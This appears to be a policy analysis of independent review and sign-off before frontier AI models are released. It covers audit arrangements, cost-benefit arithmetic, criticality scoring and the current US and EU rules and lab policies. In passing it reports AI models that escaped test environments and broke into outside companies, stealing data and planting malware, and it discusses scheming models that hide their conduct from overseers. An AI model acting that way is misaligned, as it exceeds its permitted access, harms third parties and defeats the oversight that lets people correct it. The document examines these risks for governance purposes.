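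The AI Assurance Levels do not give auditors a say over releases either, even at AAL-4, where an auditor might inspect every chip a developer owns. Publishing a bad report can put real pressure on a developer because customers, insurers and regulators may react to it, but only if they read it in time and care about what it says.

The compliance reviews that delay a company's actions are harder to classify. If a developer promises not to release a model until a reviewer finds it compliant, the reviewer has a form of sign-off, but the developer can withdraw the promise by rewriting its own framework. A hospital could make the condition harder to remove by putting it in its purchase contract, which the supplier could not change alone.

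Some rough arithmetic helps in comparing these arrangements. Let *d* be the chance that a reviewer detects a serious flaw when there is one, and *s* the chance that a detected flaw stops the release. The share of flawed releases that the review prevents is

*d* × *s*.

Access and expertise mostly raise *d*. The power to block raises *s*.

### When access and authority come apart

A paid evaluator may have full access to a model but no power to veto its release. OpenAI's arrangements come fairly close to this, since it has given some testers models with fewer safeguards and let others read the models' reasoning. If, hypothetically, such an evaluator detected 80% of serious flaws and the developer delayed the release in 30% of those cases, the review would prevent 24% of flawed releases. Even a very good evaluator can therefore achieve little if the developer rarely acts on its findings. Because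 the evaluator provides only evidence, a developer that describes the review as approval is claiming something the evaluator had no power to give.

A government body might have a veto but see little beyond the developer's own documents. Such a body provides sign-off, as the British regulator did when offshore operators needed its acceptance to start work. If the body detects 30% of serious flaws and blocks every one, it prevents 30% of flawed releases, slightly more than the much better informed evaluator. But a veto enforces the body's mistakes too. If it wrongly objects to one safe system in ten, all of those systems wait, whereas a developer can overrule an adviser's mistaken objection.

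The government body's arrangement is probably the easier of the two to fix. It can demand better access as a condition of approval, but an evaluator has no comparable way to use its access to gain a veto. The body would still need staff who could use the access. Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments can hire and keep enough of them, and would have private auditors do the examining under public rules. If the government body could rely on an evaluator that detected 80% of flaws, the share prevented would rise to 80%.

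That figure assumes that the evaluator would learn as much if its findings could stop a release, which may be too optimistic. Homewood and colleagues warn that employees may hold back from reviewers if they fear retaliation or stand to gain from a release, and they think confidential reviews can be more candid. This is a reason to have some reviewers advise privately and let someone else decide, but it is a weaker argument against having vetoes at all. If a developer would hide a serious flaw from a regulator, there is little reason to trust it without a veto.

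An internal team that reports to an independent committee of the board is harder to classify. It can have better access than any outsider, and it might count as an independent organisation under IEC 61508. If company rules forbid a release without the committee's approval, the committee has sign-off, but this is not outside sign-off. The team is also not a third-party reviewer, because its members draw salaries from the developer and may own its shares. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to approve products early to meet a launch date.

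The value of the arrangement depends on details that an organisation chart may not show. The team is in a weak position if the chief executive can dismiss its head or cut its budget, and the committee is in a weak position if the full board can overrule it whenever a release is at stake. Having an outside reviewer report directly to the committee would help. Homewood and colleagues suggest giving detailed compliance reports to boards and to bodies such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which sits outside the company's ordinary management. With an outside reviewer, the committee would have evidence that did not come from the company's own staff, and it could block a release if its members were willing to act against their own company.

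## When outside sign-off should be required

A rule requiring outside sign-off can stop a developer from releasing a system that it believes is safe enough. The argument for such a rule has five premises:

1. The system has a known gap.
2. The possible harm is severe and falls mostly on people other than the developer.
3. The developer gains from judging the gap acceptable.
4. An outsider would judge the gap better.
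5. The benefit of the outsider's judgment exceeds its cost, including the cost of delay.

The argument needs all five, so a critic only has to defeat one.

### Objections to the argument

Nearly every safety case has a known gap, so a rule based on known gaps alone would send almost every system to an outside reviewer. It would also reward developers for not looking for gaps. Lawmakers can avoid both problems by basing the sign-off requirement on what a system could do and whom it could hurt, and leaving the reviewer to search for gaps. A developer with few open gaps would still have to apply, but could expect a quick answer.

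Severe harm is harder to demonstrate for frontier AI than for aircraft or drugs. In *Check Before Launch*, Sexton (2026) argues for mandatory vetting but concedes that catastrophic harm from AI is still theoretical, although the capabilities that could cause it, especially in hacking, already exist. Carpenter (2024) lists deep uncertainty about the harms among the reasons drug-style approval might not suit frontier AI.

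There is better evidence that the harm falls on others. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched its own records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier, stealing data in one case and planting malware in another. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) point out in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* that nobody had noticed at the time. These break-ins were not severe harm as defined in the review of DeepMind's safety case, which sets the threshold at $1 billion or 100 deaths, so the claim that the harm could be severe rests on what more capable models might do. However, waiting for proof could allow severe harm to happen first. Brundage and colleagues recall that the United States made approval compulsory for new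 drugs only after a medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937.

The Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) argues that governments should improve cybersecurity rather than hold back AI, because AI did not create insecure software. But fixing software takes time, which a delayed release can provide. Sexton wants new models to go first to trusted defenders of critical infrastructure.

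Developers also have reasons to be careful, since accidents bring lawsuits and drive customers away. Boeing had the same reasons when the US aviation regulator let the company's own employees do much of the work of certifying its aircraft. Schwab writes in *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* that commercial pressure to avoid new pilot training contributed to poor scrutiny of a flawed control system on the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, killing 346 people. Commercial pressure can weaken scrutiny even when nobody lies, because a launch brings in money soon, while the harm is uncertain, comes later and falls partly on strangers.

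An outside reviewer can be useful without knowing more about a system than the people who built it, because it only has to catch some of the flaws that the developer's own checks missed. Brundage and colleagues report that two government testing bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found safety problems that developers then fixed before release. A close-knit team can also dismiss its own doubts, and an outsider is less likely to go along with this.

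Outside reviewers can also have bad incentives. The energy company Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, was an outside firm that also sold Enron consulting, though Schwab cites Enron as a failure of internal checks. Governments may have political motives. In June 2026 the US government used an export-control order to suspend Anthropic's Fable 5 model worldwide. By Sexton's account, it did so after another company told officials about a way around the model's safeguards, and those officials had taken no part in earlier safety evaluations. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining what had changed. Sexton thinks OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar capabilities, yet it drew a very different response.

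The Cato Institute (2026) complains that nobody knows what made the withheld models too dangerous to release, or what would make them safe enough. Schwab agrees that no authoritative standard exists for judging whether a company's safety framework is adequate, but wants lawmakers to create the duty first and let regulators write the standard afterwards. That would get the work started, but until the standard is written, a reviewer could refuse approval for almost any reason. A partial remedy is to set the safety objective before the review begins and require a reviewer who refuses approval to name the defeater responsible and the evidence that would resolve it.

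Whether the benefit exceeds the cost depends on the system, starting with how much harm it could do.

### Scoring criticality by severity, exposure and controllability

Car makers score criticality under ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in road vehicles. Engineers rate each hazard for severity, exposure and controllability, then look up the resulting Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL). The levels run from A to D, with D the strictest. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, applied the method to systems that steer a car to keep it in its lane, using these classes:

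| Score | Severity | Exposure | Controllability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simple to control |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Low probability | Normally controllable |
| 3 | Fatal injuries, or survival uncertain | Medium probability | Difficult or impossible to control |
| 4 | – | High probability | – |

Exposure here means the chance of being in a situation where a fault would be dangerous, such as driving fast on a highway, not the chance that the fault occurs. Controllability means how well the people involved could avoid the harm by reacting in time.

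The official lookup table gives the same results as adding the three scores. A total of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. A lower total requires only ordinary quality management. Engineers rate each hazard in many driving situations and keep the worst result.

Suppose the system steers too little on a fast divided highway and the car leaves the road. The crash could be fatal (3), cars spend a lot of time on such roads (4), and an inattentive driver could hardly recover (3). The total is 10, so the hazard rates D. With an attentive driver, NHTSA rated the same hazard B. It considered inattentive drivers because people had reportedly misused these systems, and some studies suggested that a distracted driver takes about ten seconds to refocus on the road. For cars that drive themselves without a human ready to take over, it assumed the worst controllability score. A developer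 that relies on a person to catch a system's mistakes should have to show that the person will be ready to act.

The hospital prescribing system would score 3 for severity, because a wrong dose can kill, and 4 for exposure, because orders arrive all day. A pharmacist would probably notice a tenfold overdose, which suggests 2 for controllability and level C overall. The slightly high dose of blood thinner looks normal, so it scores 3 for controllability and reaches level D.

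*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* applies the same factors to Gemini 2.5 Pro, because DeepMind had not published such an analysis. The reviewers put severity in the highest class. They considered exposure substantial because the model might work on Google products with billions of users. They did not assume good controllability, since a scheming model would hide what it was doing. They note that a similar profile in the car or aviation industry would trigger the strictest requirements, including independent assessment.

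The car makers' scale is too coarse for frontier AI. Its top severity class covers the death of one person, so a fatal prescribing error gets the same severity score as an event that kills thousands. Adding the scores also lets rarity offset severity. A fatal, uncontrollable hazard with very low exposure totals 7, which is only level A. That may be reasonable for a fault that matters only on unusual roads, but not for a model that could kill thousands through one rare misuse. If regulators use a score to decide which systems need sign-off, extreme severity alone should be enough to require it.

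### Harm that cannot be undone and gaps that no single case reveals

Even a system with a high score may not need sign-off if a cheaper safeguard would work. That depends partly on whether the harm can be undone. If it can, the developer can release the system to a few users, monitor it and withdraw it if it causes harm. Britain's financial regulator began letting firms test new products on limited groups of customers in 2015. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) reports that more than 50 financial regulators have since adopted the approach.

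A trial protects people less well when the first failure could be fatal, or when the developer cannot withdraw the system. OpenAI, for example, could not recall gpt-oss from everyone who had downloaded it. But a developer can sometimes design a system so that its mistakes are reversible. At the fourth hospital, the prescribing system could spend a month only suggesting changes. The doctors' orders would go through as written, and the pharmacists could compare them with the suggestions.

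The need for outside sign-off also depends on whether a trigger can identify the affected cases before the system acts on them. If one can, as with the hospital's orders for children, case deferral may be able to replace sign-off. No trigger identifies the faulty doses of blood thinner in advance.

Outside sign-off is therefore most needed when the harm is severe and permanent and the gap does not show in single cases. Scheming fits this description because it is covert by definition, and some of the damage it could cause, such as help with a biological weapon, would be irreversible.

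### A test for whether a review is worth its cost

Let *p* be the chance that a system has a serious flaw, and *L* the loss if the developer releases it with the flaw. Without a review, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. A reviewer with the power to block release catches a share *d* of serious flaws, which reduces the expected loss by *p* × *d* × *L*, to *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*.

Its costs are the fee *F*, the cost of delay *D*, and the reviewer's mistakes. If the reviewer wrongly blocks a safe system with probability *w*, at a cost of *B* each time, the expected cost of mistakes is (1 − *p*) × *w* × *B*. The review pays when

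*p* × *d* × *L* > *F* + *D* + (1 − *p*) × *w* × *B*.

Take some invented figures. A system has a 2% chance of a serious flaw that would cost $1 billion, and the reviewer would catch 30% of such flaws. The expected saving is

2% × 30% × $1 billion = $6 million.

The fee is $0.4 million and the delay costs $2 million. The reviewer wrongly blocks 5% of safe systems, at a cost of $20 million each. The total cost is

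$0.4 million + $2 million + (98% × 5% × $20 million) = about $3.4 million.

The review is worth having, with a net gain of about $2.6 million, but the result is sensitive to the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Saving ($ million) | Cost ($ million) | Net ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 | 3.4 | +2.6 |
| Reviewer catches 15% of flaws | 3.0 | 3.4 | −0.4 |
| Chance of a flaw is 1% | 3.0 | 3.4 | −0.4 |
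| Delay costs $5 million | 6.0 | 6.4 | −0.4 |
| Case deferral already prevents 80% of the loss | 1.2 | 3.4 | −2.2 |

Compulsory sign-off loses money if the reviewer catches less than about 17% of flaws. If the reviewer could only advise, and the developer waited for the report but acted on 30% of the flaws it identified, the saving would fall to $1.8 million, less than the fee and the delay alone would cost.

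Delay is likely to be the largest cost for a frontier developer. If holding back a model cost $100 million, then with the same 2% and 30%, the loss from a flaw would have to exceed about $16.7 billion before the review paid for itself, even with no fee and no mistakes. A loss of that size is conceivable, but Carpenter's point about uncertainty applies: nobody can say with much confidence how likely it is. In such cases the test can't settle whether to require review. But to apply it, each side has to state what it believes about the risk, and an opponent of review would have to defend a low estimate.

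*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* warns that delaying a frontier model could slow progress across the whole economy, including medicine. This harm is serious but easy to overstate, because users still have the previous model while they wait. They lose only the difference between the two models for the length of the delay. Review may also speed up adoption. According to Brundage and colleagues, industry leaders championed the 1926 US law that introduced aviation safety rules because they thought aircraft could not reach their commercial potential without federal action.

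### Why the developer would not buy the review itself

The main case for requiring review by law is that a review can be good for everyone but not worth buying for the developer. The review in the example is worth $2.6 million more than it costs, and a developer that bore the full $1 billion loss would buy it without a law. A developer that bore a tenth of the loss would refuse, because it would spend $3.4 million to save only $0.6 million. It would have to bear more than about 56% of the loss before the review was worth buying.

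Making developers pay for the harm they cause is an alternative to outside sign-off, but Guerreiro and colleagues use a mathematical model to show how it can fail. Suppose a product is worth $100 to each user, but each person's use imposes an expected cost of 50 cents on every one of 1,000 households. Each sale then does about $500 of expected harm for $100 of benefit. The developer still sells the product because it can charge $100 and bears only 50 cents of the harm itself.

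Now suppose the government charges the developer for all the damage that actually occurs. If the developer agrees that the expected harm is 50 cents per household, it expects a bill of $500 per sale and keeps the product off the market. But if it optimistically puts the harm at 5 cents, it expects a bill of only $50 and goes ahead. Full liability therefore works only if the developer is realistic about the risk. The same is true in the cost-benefit example, where a developer that bore the whole $1 billion loss but put the chance of a flaw at 1% would still decline the review.

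Guerreiro and colleagues also consider charging developers in advance, based on the regulator's own estimate of the harm. An optimistic developer might then test its product on too many people. To correct for this, the regulator would have to know what the developer believed, but the developer would have a reason to exaggerate its worries because pessimists would pay less. In the model, the best policy is for the regulator to limit the number of people in a first trial and then approve or withdraw the product. If the expected harm is low enough, these limits have no effect and the developer can release the product to everyone at once.

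This is a good argument against relying on liability alone, but a weaker one for any actual regulator. The regulator in the model shares society's view of the risk, charges no fee and has no political motives. The model also assumes that the developer can reverse the trial. If a trial could cause a catastrophe, the regulator would need to judge the evidence before anyone used the product.

Insurance might correct a developer's optimism, since an insurer sets its price from its own view of the risk. But *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains that insurers can regulate an activity only as far as the law makes someone liable for it. Some insurers exclude all AI-related harm, according to Brundage and colleagues. Freedman and Hadfield say that insurers have no trusted outside basis for judging catastrophic AI risk. If so, insurance depends on independent review and cannot yet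 replace it. Liability also cannot make a company pay for more damage than it and its insurers can afford.

### Compulsory, tiered and voluntary review

Supporters of compulsory vetting argue that developers can leave a voluntary scheme at any time. Brundage and colleagues, who want auditing to become widespread, add that voluntary review can penalise careful developers, who pay for it while competitors make similar safety claims more cheaply. Sexton would require either CAISI or licensed private firms to decide whether each new frontier model is safe before its launch. Any decision to block a model would have a time limit. Freedman and Hadfield also support using licensed private firms.

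Sexton sees drawbacks to both government and private review. A government agency could take years over a decision that developers need in months, and a president could interfere with the agency. Private reviewers paid by the companies they examine could become rubber stamps. CAISI's budget is $15 million, and Sexton thinks it needs at least $100 million a year under either arrangement.

A deadline would limit the delay, but it can also weaken the review. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposal that would require CAISI to evaluate each model before release but would not let it block the release. If CAISI missed the deadline, the developer could go ahead. The institute concluded that the requirement would be binding only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up.

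A second group would require sign-off only above some level of risk. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes regulating the most sophisticated systems before they cause harm, and notes that only five to ten US firms produce them, at a cost of hundreds of millions or billions of dollars per system. Few start-ups, university labs or open-source developers would fall under such a rule, which largely answers the objection in *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* that they, unlike big companies, cannot afford lawyers and delays. For those that did, a basic audit would cost less than 1% as much as the model, even at $600,000, the top of Brundage and colleagues' estimate.

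A threshold based on development cost would miss dangerous models as they became cheaper to build, and one that covered only models near the state of the art would drop older models that could still do harm. Neither would cover the hospital system, which could kill patients even if a small company built it for a few million dollars. The system's criticality is a better reason to require review than its developer's size. But a $0.4 million review fee could put a small supplier out of business, so the hospitals that want the system might have to share the cost.

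Opponents of mandatory vetting want a better-funded CAISI to test models in partnership with developers. The Center for Data Innovation says that the major developers have generally not objected to giving the government access. In *An "FDA for AI" at the White House?*, Rozenshtein, Frazier and Ball (2026) discuss a voluntary "kick the tires" scheme that Frazier and Ball have proposed, and the executive branch's lack of clear legal authority to require vetting. Voluntary testing can start sooner and may encourage developers to be more open. It is least reliable when a test goes badly just before a valuable launch, because the developer then has the most to gain from ignoring the result.

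The tiered position has the best support, because the benefits of review vary widely between systems. Sign-off should be compulsory for frontier models that could do severe and permanent harm through flaws that single cases do not reveal, as long as reviewers can catch enough of those flaws to justify the delay. Voluntary testing is a reasonable way to find out whether they can. If a reviewer runs out of time, the developer could go ahead with a limited trial of a system whose mistakes people can undo, but should wait if the harm would be permanent.

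## What laws and company policies require now

As of early December 2026, no statute in the United States or the European Union requires a frontier developer to get an outsider's approval before it releases a model. Most existing rules only require the developer to hire a reviewer and hear the result. In Illinois, auditors will check whether a developer followed its own safety plan. The White House Accord, the EU's Code of Practice, and the policies of Anthropic and OpenAI provide for outside opinions on a model or its safeguards, but the developer still decides. Only the EU's rules for products such as medical devices and for some biometric systems require an outsider's approval.

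| Rule | What sets off a review | Who picks the reviewer | What the reviewer may see | What follows from a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 (law; audits from 2028) | Every year, for frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | The developer | Everything "reasonably necessary" | The developer publishes a redacted report; the state may sue over violations |
| White House Accord (voluntary) | Joining the Accord | The developer | Whatever the developer agrees to show | A board committee should make sure the company fixes the problem |
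| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | A new model that poses systemic risk, with two exemptions | The developer | "Adequate" access to the model and information about it | The developer decides whether the risk is acceptable; the European Commission can intervene |
| EU AI Act, for certain products and biometric systems (law) | Plans to sell the system, or to change it substantially | Usually the provider, from bodies that governments have approved | Technical documents, data and, if necessary, the model itself | No certificate, so no sale |
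| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | A "highly capable" model with a heavily redacted risk report, or a request from the company's trust | Anthropic, with the trust's approval | All or nearly all of the risk report | The reviewer can criticise the company publicly |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025) | OpenAI decides that a release warrants it | OpenAI | Whatever OpenAI provides | OpenAI's leaders decide |

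### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) is the first US law to require outside audits of large AI developers. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, it passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0. The governor signed it in early July 2026. It applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, including affiliates' revenue. It would not apply to a small supplier of hospital software, which would meet neither threshold.

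Each of these developers must hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. It must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. This broadly means the risk that a model will contribute, in one incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of damage. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including how it decides that a model is dangerous and how it uses third parties. The law does not set the danger thresholds or a standard for how well the safeguards must work.

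The result is a compliance review, as Homewood and colleagues use the term. Suppose a developer promises to test each model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and to add safeguards if the model scores above 70%. An auditor could report that the developer skipped the test. But a developer that kept its promise would comply even if the 70% threshold was far too high. One provision lets auditors go slightly further, because it forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor could object if a developer called a risk low when its own evidence plainly contradicted this. But the provision exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and reasonable people can disagree about most known gaps.

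The access rules are fairly strong. The auditor gets all material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted copies of whatever the developer has published under the Act. However, the developer can make the auditor read documents on its premises and can forbid copying or note-taking. These precautions protect trade secrets but would make it hard for anyone to check the auditor's work later.

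The auditor's report must describe any material deviation from the rules and recommend improvements. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It does not have to delay a release, whatever the report contains. Only the state attorney general can sue. Failing to have the audit done is one of the violations that carry a penalty (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The maximum penalties are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). For a developer that just met the revenue threshold, $3 million would be 0.6% of annual revenue.

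Bad publicity may be a stronger deterrent, but it could come late. The Act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, and a developer that released a model every four months would release three in each yearly audit cycle. Illinois still goes further than California and New York, which, according to Latham & Watkins, require large developers to describe how they use outside assessors but do not require an audit.

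### Rules for auditors in California and Virginia

Illinois lets the developer judge whether an auditor is competent, subject to general requirements about expertise and financial interests. California and Virginia have started instead with rules for the auditors. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes the measures, all of which became law in 2026. The coalition campaigns for such laws and advised on some of these.

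California's SB 813 calls for a state agency to convene working groups, which will develop standards and procedures for independent verification organisations, the private bodies that would check AI developers. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or carrying out an AI audit. Virginia's HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study how the state could license verification organisations and to recommend a law, which legislators might consider in early 2027.

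None of these measures requires a developer to undergo a review, so the first three questions in the table have no answer yet. These measures could still affect the Illinois audits. Several frontier developers have their headquarters in California, and if an auditor has to register there to examine them, California's register could keep out unqualified firms that Illinois would have let a developer hire. The register's value will depend on what applicants have to prove, since a register open to any firm would make auditors easier to find but wouldn't improve their quality.

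### Federal bills, a voluntary review and a forced withdrawal

Congress has considered stronger rules but has not passed them. The VET AI Act, first introduced in the Senate in 2024, would direct a federal standards agency to write voluntary guidelines for independent verifiers. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would bar developers from deploying an advanced system unless they took part in a Department of Energy testing programme. This is closer to requiring sign-off, but developers would not have to pass the tests.

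In June 2026, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act the same week that OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. OpenAI's blueprint, discussed earlier, proposes compulsory testing without the power to block a release.

Duball reported at the end of September, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, that Congress was at an impasse and President Trump still opposed AI legislation. A federal law could also remove some existing requirements. Anthropic drafted a bill that leaked in October, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought it might be no better than no bill because it would override so much state law. Any bill Congress hasn't passed by the end of its term in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

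The executive branch has relied on voluntary review instead. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order that set up a framework for reviewing "covered frontier models" before release. Seventeen months earlier, he had revoked President Biden's order, which placed compulsory duties on developers (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, 2026). Under the new order, the government can have access to a model for up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). The order expressly disclaims any licensing requirement.

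Ten days later the Commerce Department issued the export-control order that suspended Fable 5. It covered Anthropic's two most advanced models, which the company could not restore until 1 July. The government also asked OpenAI to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI agreed. Lawfare's analysis calls the combination a licensing system in practice. A developer would have good reason to treat it as one, because it is hard to refuse an invitation to show officials a model first when they can take it off the market for 19 days.

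This has serious defects as a form of sign-off, though. No published rule specified for Anthropic what would trigger a withdrawal, who would judge the evidence or what would end the suspension. The government could clearly stop a release, but nobody outside it can estimate how often officials would detect a real flaw or stop a safe model by mistake. Export controls also have a different purpose, which is to restrict who receives a technology, and they do not require the government to examine a safety case.

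### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI business, which is part of SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of control:

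1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and ensures that they do not hack other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

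On paper, the external auditor's assignment is better than that of an auditor in Illinois, because a control can follow the company's plan exactly and still fail to stop a model from escaping its test environment. Models at several of these companies had already escaped. Letting the auditor report to the board also helps, since a chief executive could otherwise receive a bad report and tell no one.

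But the Accord does not define an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it leaves open who is qualified, what independence requires and how to handle conflicts of interest. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) makes a similar complaint. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits, and the second article is also by an auditor, so both writers could profit from stricter rules, but their criticism is correct. One signatory could pay for a few days of interviews and another for a year-long examination at the second of Brundage and colleagues' assurance levels, and both could truthfully say they had hired an external auditor.

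The Accord also creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball found no mechanism for enforcing it. At a meeting with the administration on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an auditor and form the internal team by 31 December 2026, and to put their own minimum internal standards for their controls in place a month later, by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The commitment on boards is looser still, since each company will only "aim" to hold a committee meeting by the end of January, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

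### When the EU's Code of Practice asks for outside evaluators

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over a model. These duties are presumed to apply if a model's training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. Developers can show compliance by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta declined when it came out, but the Act's duties apply either way.

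Developers that sign the Code's chapter on safety agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate a model for each systemic risk, in addition to running their own tests. A developer can skip the outside evaluation of a risk only if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process, or if the developer started looking for an evaluator early and found nobody suitable. The Code's example of a proper search is a public call that stays open for 20 business days.

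The exemption for similar models makes sense for a smaller version of an existing product, which is unlikely to add new dangers. It is harder to justify for a new flagship model, because improvements in planning or coding may also make the model more dangerous. The developer also makes the comparison itself, and that comparison would not reveal a hidden flaw.

The exemption for lack of evaluators is more troubling, because qualified people are most likely to be scarce for the newest and least understood risks, where an outside opinion would be most useful. To compensate, the Code directs the developer to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. A developer that took this seriously might add safeguards or narrow the release, but a developer could also just mention the uncertainty in its report and release the model on schedule.

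Evaluators should receive adequate access, time and information. Once a model is released, the Code also calls for giving outside researchers free access to the most capable version on the market and the version with the fewest safeguards. If their findings are bad, the developer judges whether the risk is acceptable under criteria it wrote. It must then report its reasoning to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

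The Commission has the stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer does not need the Commission's permission to release a model.

### Which high-risk systems need an outside assessor

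The AI Act has a separate set of rules for "high-risk" systems, which it defines by their use. Providers of these systems must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, human oversight and accuracy. Most providers can do the assessment themselves, but some need a notified body, an independent organisation that a national government has approved to certify products.

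| Type of system | Who assesses it | Duties start |
|---|---|---|
| AI that is, or helps to keep safe, a product whose own safety law requires outside assessment, such as many medical devices | A notified body | 2 August 2028 |
| Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition | The provider, if it fully applies official EU standards; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| AI for critical infrastructure, education, hiring, credit and public benefits, policing, migration, courts and elections | The provider | 2 December 2027 |

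The original dates were August 2027 for products and August 2026 for the other systems. The EU postponed them in an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). Existing product laws apply in the meantime.

Where the Act requires assessment by a notified body, the provider cannot lawfully sell the system in the EU without that body's certificate, and a substantial change requires a new assessment. The provider normally chooses and pays the body. For police and immigration biometrics, a public authority does the assessment instead. Assessors can examine the training and test data, and can demand access to the model itself if they have no other reasonable way to check it. They must give reasons for refusing a certificate, and the provider can appeal.

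The Act does not use the severity of possible harm to decide which systems need outside certification. Wrongly rejecting an asylum claim can lead to someone's death, but the provider of software that helps assess such claims can certify its own work. The Act's recitals explain that certifiers have long experience with product safety but little outside it, so lawmakers limited their role "at least in an initial phase". That is a fair reason to start slowly, but it doesn't show that self-assessment is adequate for uses such as asylum decisions.

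The hospital prescribing system would probably need certification from a notified body, an independent assessor, because EU medical-device law already requires this for software that guides treatment when an error could kill. The assessor could refuse to certify the system for children until the supplier had tested it on them. But the certificate covers the product and its intended use, not each hospital that installs it, so the fourth hospital would still need its own check before switching the system on.

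Frontier models do not need certification from a notified body just because they are powerful. A company that builds a medical device around one may need to have the device certified, while the model's developer remains under the Code of Practice and the Commission's supervision.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have promised

Anthropic publishes regular risk reports under its Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 3 of the policy, introduced in February 2026, made outside review compulsory only in limited circumstances. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the model must be "highly capable", which is a very high bar, and Anthropic must judge that it has "significantly redacted" the report. The second condition is meant to let someone independent see the evidence when the public can't. But a fully published report on an extremely dangerous model would not require outside review, even though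 most readers could not assess the report themselves.

Version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy, from April 2026, made review less dependent on the company's own judgment. It gave the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an external review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers. The trust also elects a majority of the board, so its request would be hard to ignore. But the policy does not require the trust to request a review, and the trustees depend partly on the company's briefings to know when they should request one.

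According to GovAI, the policy also requires both the board and the trust to approve the risk report if Anthropic wants to go ahead partly because a model adds little to the danger that competitors' models already pose. This sign-off is internal, because the trust is part of the company's governance. Anthropic can also change the rules, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July.

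Anthropic has allowed more review than the policy requires. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR used a private version of the August report and extensive unpublished data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic could redact non-public information from the review, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so. METR published the review in November, nearly four months after 15 July, so even an alarming conclusion would have come too late to delay those models.

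A newer arrangement may shorten that lag. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. These evaluators could see a problem while a model was still in training. But Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it. For now, their access and reporting depend on agreements with the company.

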